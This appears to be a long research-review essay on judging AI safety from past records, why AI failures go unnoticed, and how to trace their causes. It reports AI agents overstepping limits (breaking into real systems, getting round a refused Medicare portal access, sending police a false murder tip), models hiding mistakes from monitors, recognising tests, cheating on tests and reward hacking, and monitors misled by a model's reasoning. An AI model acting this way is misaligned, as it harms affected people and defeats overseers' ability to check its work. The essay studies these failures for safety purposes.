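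The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983, and in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%. Similarly, a million clean uses of an AI system are compatible with a rate of three disasters per million, which would mean 3,000 disasters in a billion uses. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so a billion uses would take at most two weeks.

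The bound is the highest risk that the record doesn't rule out, and it makes a poor forecast. Used as one, it would make a new treatment with 100 clean uses look thirty times as dangerous as an old one known to kill one patient in a thousand, only because the new one has a shorter record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything people know about the risk. The record alone doesn't determine a single forecast. After a million clean uses, two standard ways of representing complete ignorance about *p* give forecasts of about 1,000 and about 500 disasters in the next billion uses.

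Assuming that tests are independent usually makes AI records look better than they are. If 10,000 people ask a model much the same question, their conversations may amount to little more than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and is sure the software has some fault, a long enough run of clean tests can reduce confidence that failures are rare. This is presumably because the run starts to look like one test repeated many times. It doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software might be perfect.

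After every update, developers must also decide whether the old record still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry over evidence from before a change if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. That judgment can be wrong, as it was when OpenAI thought the flattery update was an improvement.

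### Gaining confidence in stages

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are as safe as the average American driver would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask the more modest question of how much longer cars with a clean record so far can run before the risk of a first accident becomes unacceptable.

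The calculation starts with a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and assumes the worst about everything else. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through its past operation without an accident. The chance of getting through *k* times as much operation in the future is then

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

A cautious assessor uses the value of *x* that makes the chance of no accident smallest. That value describes a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, it is about 0.7, which gives a 94% chance of no accident.

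This lets developers expand gradually, but it depends heavily on how confident they were at the start that the system has no dangerous fault. To be 95% confident that the system will have no accident while operating as much again as it already has, they need an initial confidence of 82%. They need 92% for five times as much operation and 95% for a hundred times, where the accident-free record adds almost nothing to their initial confidence.

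An accident-free record supports confidence for less time when use is growing. If *k* is 5 and the number of cars stays the same, one year without an accident supports confidence in the next five. If the fleet grows by the same number of cars every month, total operation rises with the square of time, and one year without an accident supports confidence in only about the next year and a half. AI products can spread faster than that. If use doubles every month, the record supports confidence in only about the next two and a half months, however long the product has run without an accident.

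In a short later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that the danger in early use comes mostly from the chance that the safety claim is wrong. Suppose that engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and that if they are wrong it might fail once in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk of the next use is

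0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total risk is ten thousand times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the claim. If engineers lowered the claimed risk to one failure in a trillion, the total would barely change.

Bishop and colleagues think their method suits vehicles with limited jobs in protected places, such as a truck in a mine. They doubt anyone would have much initial confidence that a car sold to the public for use on any road is free of dangerous faults. Such confidence seems even harder to get for a general-purpose AI model, which people use for tasks its developers never considered. Starting small is still sensible, because a fault then reaches fewer people, but it doesn't limit the damage from a failure that can spread on its own.

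### Records that only survivors can read

For failures that would kill everyone, even a long clean record can mislead, because anyone alive to check it would find it clean whether the danger was large or small. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers. They had asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in mind.

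The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and a simple example suggests that survival can be evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 planets have a harmless technology and 1,000 have one that kills everybody on nine planets out of ten. Afterwards, 1,100 planets have survivors, and 1,000 of those have the harmless technology. Someone who knew only that they lived on a surviving planet could be about 91% confident that their technology was harmless, up from 50%. Whether people on Earth may reason this way depends on whether they should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened, which philosophers dispute.

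Either way, the number that matters most in the earlier calculation is *u*, the probability that a failure is unsurvivable. We can't estimate it from the record, because an unsurvivable failure would have left nobody to record it.

A milder version of the problem affects ordinary AI failures. A researcher who asks companies how their coding agents have performed will hear only from companies that are still in business, and will miss any company that closed after an agent destroyed the only copy of its customer records.

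## Which AI failures get noticed

A company can survive a failure for weeks without noticing it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Indian Express, its task was to summarise public data on medical spending, and when it was denied access to the data by one route, it tried another. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government in September.

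On 18 July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

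AI failures can go unnoticed for at least four reasons, and several can apply at once. Each case may look normal on its own, the harm may build slowly across a whole society, the system may hide the failure, or nobody may be looking for it.

### Faults that no single case reveals

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and anyone in the top 3% automatically qualified. Hospitals and insurers applied such software to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

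At the hospital in the study, Black patients at the cut-off had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, and white patients with the same score had 3.8. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this gap in illness would have raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

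A doctor looking at one patient's score would have seen nothing odd. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs wouldn't have exposed the bias either, because the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattery update had the same weakness, since it relied on the kind of approval that had caused the flattery. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had scores, race and medical records for nearly 50,000 patients, and could compare the health of people with equal scores. Fixing the bias was much easier than noticing it. The software's maker worked with the researchers to change what the score predicted, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

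A conversation can go wrong in a similar way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old who talked to a companion chatbot for months before he died by suicide. The paper argues that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss it. It doesn't establish that every message in this case was harmless on its own. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a related concern from an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026, which argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops.

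Sometimes a fault is visible but hard to tell from chance variation. In August 2025, three software bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Users complained early in the month, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), staff could hardly tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

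Some invented numbers show why waiting helped. Suppose 1,000 users complain on an ordinary day and a bug makes 50 more complain each day. The daily total typically varies by about 30 by chance, so one day of extra complaints is weak evidence of a bug. Over ten days the bug adds 500 complaints, while chance typically moves the total by only about 100. People can notice small faults like this if they keep count and nothing else changes in the meantime.

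### Harm spread across a society

Counting failures works only when people know what to count. *What failure looks like*, Christiano's 2019 essay, describes a future he feared, in which AI systems keep improving whatever people measure, so the measurements keep looking good.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made a related argument, mainly about power, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose the leverage that came with them, even if every AI system does what its owner asked. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The companies can also spend money lobbying for laws that favour them, which weakens people's position further. Political scientists have long made a similar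 argument about governments that depend on oil revenue.

People would probably notice if growing use of AI reduced human influence, but they might not recognise it as a failure. Governments publish figures on jobs, wages and tax every few months, and people who lose their livelihoods complain. They could also ask an AI system what was happening to them. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of human influence as well. But wages fall for many reasons, and each step towards using more AI would benefit someone who could defend it. For now, the argument that humans would lose influence this way rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, so nobody can say how fast it would happen, or whether it would happen at all.

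Slow harm may also weaken people's ability to notice it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) raises the concern that repeated good experiences make people rely on a system more than its record justifies. Severe errors may then be too rare to correct this overreliance. If a hospital's radiologists accept an AI system's readings for ten years, few of them may still be able to tell when it is wrong. The paper offers a framework but no new data, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

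### Failures that the system hides

The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that behave well because good behaviour gains them influence, an idea close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Companies have so far reported concealment on a smaller, more local scale.

An agent working on a long task writes summaries of its progress, which it then uses to continue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used these summaries to instruct itself to hide its mistakes. In an example from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, an agent that couldn't find some historical figures proposed to invent plausible ones and tell the user only if asked. OpenAI detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training the later GPT-6 Astra. These percentages count only what the monitors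 caught, so the lower rate could mean that Astra hides mistakes less often or that it hides them in ways the monitors miss.

A system can also mislead a monitor without any sign that it meant to. After the cybersecurity tests in which Claude reached the open internet, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and judged that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the incidents.

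Some models recognise tests, which makes good results harder to interpret. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests that tempted it to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model had often remarked that the situations looked like tests, and Anthropic said it didn't trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nine months later, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia tip during a far more mundane exercise. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (reported by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

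OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People tend to assume the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped OpenAI compare models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. This is reassuring about the misbehaviour OpenAI already knows how to recognise in real use. For misbehaviour its monitors miss, OpenAI has no real-use rate to compare with the test rate.

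### Failures that nobody looks for

OpenAI reads its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and its policy was not to reward models for that reasoning in training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior, much like the programmers in Wentworth's story who hid their error messages. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had nevertheless rewarded models based partly on their written reasoning.

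When a company accidentally breaks a rule like this, training continues, and the model's reasoning may even look better. To notice the mistake, someone has to compare what the training software does with what the policy allows. OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had made the affected models harder to monitor, and concluded that it was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's reviewer broadly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and thought OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying those models that the news would otherwise have caused. It is hard to be certain, because a model that had learned to keep problems out of its visible reasoning might look much like one that had none to hide.

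Missing safeguards can also go unnoticed. People complain when a filter blocks too much, but contractors whose chats run without one have no reason to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said it disclosed failures like this one partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems.

An accident at one company can prompt another to look for its own. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began searching its records in July 2026 because of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic examined about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, the earliest from April. The search had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January,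 in those transcripts.

The lags that the two companies have reported vary from days to months.

| Failure in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed | Detection lag | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | January | August | About 7 months | 9 September |
| Three further break-ins by Claude models | From April | July | Up to about 3 months | 30 July |
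| OpenAI model uses access keys exposed in public code | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days | September |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | September |
| OpenAI model writes stray instructions into its own summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days | September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October |

Users exposed the GPT-4o flattery in about three days because they could see it and had somewhere to complain. Most of the failures in the table happened in tests or training, where no customers saw them. The table also includes only failures that someone found. An undiscovered failure from January would already have gone unnoticed for longer than any of these, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table's figures.

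Anthropic first searched cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then widened the search to tests that used real websites, to training and to its own use of Claude, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. That order may help explain why the company took so long to find the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that the search found cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around demands for a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching pages.

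Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic admitted that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions might therefore have passed the tip. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. He also said the system should have treated it as a warning sign when the Medicare agent was refused and tried another way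 in.

Anthropic says that the incidents in its October report had minimal real-world impact. The police agreed that their own safeguards had limited the effects but called the delay "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Both views seem fair. A safeguard that prevents harm without alerting anyone can hide a near miss. The spam filter kept the tip away from detectives, so it also kept them from discovering that an AI system was writing to them.

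Anthropic has since turned off internet access in its internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Searching old records is still a huge job. After finding the January incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the scan flagged 9.2 million. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 working years to review them, so Anthropic used Claude. Using Claude makes the search possible, but a reviewer that resembles the system under review may overlook the same things.

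OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. In late September, Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Some came from deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and most were not known to have harmed anyone. People found so many at once mainly because they had started looking, so the number is weak evidence that AI agents had recently become worse.

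### What incident databases leave out

People outside the companies can't search those transcripts and often rely on public databases of AI incidents. Jiao and colleagues used three of these databases to collect 1,331 incidents involving children. Two researchers classified the harm in each incident and the failure most directly involved.

Sexualisation was the most commonly reported type of harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, often involving fake nude images. Compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that these figures describe what the public hears about and don't show which harm is more common. Reporting favours sudden events that a newspaper can describe or a lawyer can act on. A child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never be reported. They also listed desensitisation, in which repeated exposure makes disturbing things seem normal, as a possible harm,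 but found no incidents of it.

The study's definition of an incident adds to the bias because it requires a discrete event or episode that became public. That is reasonable for a study of incidents, but it excludes most harm that builds up over many ordinary interactions.

The size of this bias matters a great deal. For any two kinds of harm,

ratio in the database = true ratio × ratio of their chances of being reported

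The database contains four cases of sexualisation for every case of compulsive use. If a case of sexualisation were 40 times as likely to reach the database, compulsive use would actually be ten times as common as sexualisation. The figure of 40 is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one. Collecting more reports in the same way wouldn't help, because the larger database would have the same bias.

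Incident databases are still good evidence that a kind of harm exists, and they can show how it came about, but a lack of reports is poor evidence that the harm is rare. To estimate how common compulsive use is, researchers would need to survey a random sample of children, including those whose families have never complained.

### Two versions and one signal

Computer scientists have a theory of learning from incomplete feedback, called partial monitoring. In *Partial Monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2014) analyse a learner that repeatedly chooses an action, suffers a loss it may not see, and receives a signal. They measure the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus the loss it would have suffered by always choosing the best single action.

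Suppose a company must choose each day between two versions of a chatbot. One is harmless and the other does one unit of harm a day, but users like both equally, so the company sees the same approval whichever it chooses.

| | If version A is harmful | If version B is harmful | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A for a day | 1 | 0 | Approval |
| Use B for a day | 0 | 1 | Approval |

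Since the signal is always the same, the company will behave the same way whichever version is harmful. Over *T* days, let *N*ₐ be the average number of days on which it uses A, and *N*ᵦ the average number on which it uses B. Its expected regret is *N*ₐ if A is harmful and *N*ᵦ if B is. Because

*N*ₐ + *N*ᵦ = *T*

at least one of these is *T*/2 or more. In the worse case the company does harm on at least half of all days, however long it runs the chatbot and however cleverly it analyses the approval. In the earlier example of two buttons, a learner who could see its rewards lost at most 1 in total.

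Now suppose the company has a third option, an audit that costs as much as five days of harm and reveals which version is harmful. One audit limits the total loss to 5, however long the chatbot runs. Guessing would lead to a loss of at least *T*/2 in the worse case, so the audit is worthwhile if the chatbot will run for more than ten days.

Real audits are noisier. Suppose that each costs 1, and that after *m* audits the company can still misjudge the difference between the versions by about 1/√*m*. Its total loss is then roughly

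*m* + *T*/√*m*

This is smallest when *m* = (*T*/2)^(2/3). Over a million days, the company should buy about 6,300 audits and would lose about 19,000 in total, less than 2% of what it would lose by using the harmful version every day.

Bartók and colleagues proved that every problem of this kind with a finite number of actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes. In the easiest, one action is always best and regret is zero. In the other three, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, *T*^(2/3) or *T*, ignoring constants and logarithms. It grows like √*T* when the actions worth considering provide enough information to compare them, and like *T*^(2/3) when the learner must sometimes get that information by taking an action it would otherwise avoid, such as running an audit. It grows like *T* when no combination of signals can distinguish the good choice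 from the bad one. Over a million rounds, these rates come to about 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000.

Obermeyer and colleagues in effect moved a problem out of the hopeless class by using medical records, which the hospital already had. The records could reveal that the software underserved Black patients, which cost data could never have done. The theory helps less with harms that nobody has imagined, because it assumes that the learner knows the full table of losses and signals, and a company that has never thought of a harm won't know which audit would detect it.

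## Which AI failures can be traced to a cause

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, engineers from its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the position of the turntable, which moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. They redesigned that part and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

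Four more patients then received overdoses, and three died from them. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the company's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within days it gave another patient a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. It appeared when she corrected a mistyped entry within a few seconds, which left part of the machine set up for the wrong treatment.

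The final accident, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software fault. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard account in 1993, thought nobody could determine which software errors caused the first three accidents. They reported that an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault as the machine in Tyler. On the older model, the fault only blew fuses, because separate hardware stopped the beam when the settings didn't match. The manufacturer had left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

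The software fault and the missing hardware both caused the deaths in Tyler. Correcting the fault would have prevented only more accidents like those in Tyler, but the hardware would probably have prevented what happened in Yakima too.

AI failures have causes at several levels. An investigator can ask whose system acted, at which step it went wrong, whether the agent or its environment was at fault, what in its training caused the behavior, and who decided to run it that way.

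### Whose system

The Philadelphia police couldn't have known from the false murder tip that a Claude model had sent it, but Anthropic could find out because it had kept the transcripts.

The cause of a failure may lie in a system that belongs to someone other than the model's developer, even when everyone knows which model acted. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 published incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had set. Three occurred in tests connected with the same outside evaluator, Irregular, and involved models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. In all three, the agent could reach the open internet and the test's target matched a real system. A developer that studied only its own model might have missed this pattern.

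The shared environment doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Google's Gemini stopped in each of its three intrusions once it identified the target as real, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried on.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and treat separate failures as one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August 2026. It thought they came from materially different circumstances and control failures, and warned that treating them as the same problem would lead companies to the wrong remedy.

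### Which step

An agent's log may contain many mistakes that it later corrects or that make no difference. Researchers therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*(*i*) be the run as it would have gone if someone had corrected step *i* and let the system continue. The decisive step is

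*i*\* = min{ *i* : *Z*(*τ*(*i*)) = 0 }

*DeFA* (2026) describes one method for finding this step and gives an example in which several agents answer a question about film rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table from the web. At step 16, another uses the table to compare two rankings, and at step 19 the system gives a wrong count. Correcting the count at step 19 would make the task succeed, but so would correcting the earlier comparison at step 16. Human annotators and DeFA both traced the failure to step 16.

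The usual definition of the decisive error doesn't always pick the step that most needs fixing. If one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 6, the decisive error by that definition is step 4. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) would choose step 6, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. A developer might sensibly repair either agent. Even with a shared definition, the experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues agreed less about which step was at fault than about which agent was. Their first independent labels scored 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

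The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs with human labels. The best methods at the time identified the responsible agent in about 54% of runs and the decisive step in about 14%, while some methods did worse than guessing.

Results have improved a good deal since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the visible failure and trace which earlier outputs it relied on. They look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and they use a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have saved the task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply ask recent models to find the step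 that caused the failure.

| Method | Correct step, shorter logs | Correct step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% |

The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' percentages suggest they tested on only 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones. If so, the best result on longer logs is 11 out of 28, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 24% to 58%. Still, a recent model with a simple prompt seems to do about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model, and both pick the wrong step at least half the time on longer logs.

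Models may have more information about the decisive step than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several small models as they read the logs. One of them, Qwen 7B, found the step in 13% of shorter logs when asked directly, while the classifier found it in 48%. But the classifier had trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning which steps annotators tend to blame.

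More complete records also make failures easier to trace. Who&When includes what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, without these inputs, developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases. Chen's team collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs, its tool use and the design of the system. With these records, their best method for reading logs found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% when they withheld the inputs and the information about the system. Letting the method rerun the system from suspicious points raised its success rate to 33%.

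Most of these failures occurred in question-answering and software-repair tasks, where someone could check the final answer. That makes them relatively easy to trace, but the methods still missed about two-thirds of the decisive steps.

### Running the failure again

In Liao and colleagues' method, a language model reads the log and predicts what would have happened if a step had been corrected, without rerunning the task. The people who labelled Who&When also relied on expert judgment, so a score on this benchmark measures agreement with their labels, which may be wrong.

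Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a person or model reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. They cite an experiment that placed the same wrong claim either in a model's own reasoning or in a message from a user or tool. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user or tool. Someone reading the logs would have seen that the model failed to correct a mistake, but might not have guessed that the claim's apparent source mattered so much.

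An agent restored from a saved state may not repeat its original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's state at 24 points in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. When that position was restored too, every copy matched the original.

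This test shows that agreement between copies is a poor check on whether they reproduce the original. But the test involved no language model, and the departures never changed the final result, so existing explanations of agent failures could still be right.

An investigator often can't replay a commercial model exactly, because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. A decisive step then has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Suppose an agent fails 60% of the time from some point, and 40% of the time after a correction. To test just that one suspected step, an investigator would need about 95 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

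Researchers can avoid some of this work by creating failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and inserting one error. The labels are much more certain than expert judgments, though inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves.

### Agent or environment

An agent can also fail because someone gave it a broken task. *Verifying the Verifiers* studied whether people and AI models could tell broken software engineering tasks from the agent's own failures. People agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The best AI judge, which could run the code, scored 0.83. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes. A company that relied on a weaker judge might keep repairing its tests and leave the agent's faults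 in place.

When an agent does something forbidden, the agent and the environment usually both contribute. Bouke separates their contributions with a simple product. Let *a* be the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits, and *b* the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. The chance that it actually has an effect outside those limits is

*e* = *ab*

In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%), because the environment let through only 13% of the attempts. Someone who counted only the successes might think the model usually respected the prohibition. If the model attempted the action just as often in an environment that let through half of its attempts, it would succeed in 46% of runs.

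This resembles the difference between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware kept the resulting errors from reaching patients, so years of safe treatments revealed little about the software.

Agents can also try repeatedly, so Bouke adds the chance that they stop. Suppose an agent has a task it can't complete within its limits. On each try it has a chance *e* of getting outside them and a chance *g* of stopping safely, for instance by reporting that the task is impossible. The chance that it gets outside within *K* tries is

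(*e* / (*e* + *g*)) × (1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)^*K*)

As an invented example, suppose *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%, so *e* is 1%. If the agent never stops, its chance of getting outside in 100 tries is 63%. If it has a 4% chance of stopping on each try, its chance of getting outside falls to 20%, although each try is as dangerous as before.

Real agents seem to respond to having a way to hand off or stop a task. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible programming tasks, but on only 9% when it could refer the task to a person. These totals don't show whether the model simply stopped earlier or also became less inclined to cheat. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a cybersecurity test, but a configuration error kept the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into real systems during the test.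 An investigator who looked only at the break-in might try to make the model less persistent and leave the abort command broken.

Bouke acknowledges that the product has a limit, because *a* isn't a fixed property of the agent. What an agent attempts depends partly on what the environment offers. He describes an experiment that varied whether the agent had an opportunity to do harm and whether its restrictions were degraded. Without an opportunity, the agent never lost control in the study's sense. With one, it did so in about 9% of runs when the restrictions were intact and 55% when they were degraded. It makes little sense to ask what share of the 55% belongs to the environment, since removing the opportunity would eliminate all of it and restoring the restrictions would eliminate most of it. A developer can make whichever repair is cheaper or more reliable, and ideally would make both.

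In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's limits, and 19 involved open internet access. This is weaker evidence about environments in general than it looks, because incidents tend to become public when something gets through. If barriers had stopped a thousand other attempts, few of those attempts would appear in the audit. Published reports also rarely include the number of failed attempts before one succeeded, so nobody can calculate *a* or *b* from them.

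Nine of the reports don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. A second reader examined the same reports independently and agreed with the first reader on that question only 55% of the time.

Only one of the 22 incidents happened in deployment, the deletion of a production database in July 2025 (apparently the Replit case). The others came from evaluations, internal tests and training. Customers' agents may exceed their limits less often, since ordinary products have safeguards that some tests remove. But developers have also been searching their own records, which most customers have neither the staff nor a reason to do. Bouke also required a first-hand report from a developer, evaluator or public body, which excludes many failures that customers mentioned only online.

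### Which part of training

A log can show that an agent kept trying to do something forbidden, but the cause may lie in training that finished months earlier. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no such answers.

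An investigator who searched the training examples for hostility towards humans would have found none. The broader effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, disappeared when they kept the assistant's code the same but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the context as well as the code, because in the original examples the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

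Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 with programming tasks from the company's real training. A model that learned to cheat on the tasks, for instance by ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass, also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. To trace the sabotage to its cause, an investigator would therefore have to suspect the programming training, which seems unrelated, and then notice whether its instructions permitted cheating.

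A developer can sometimes repair a model's behaviour without finding the cause. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to emergent misalignment, and largely reversed the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred good examples. But a company that reuses the same faulty data for its next model may have to make the repair again.

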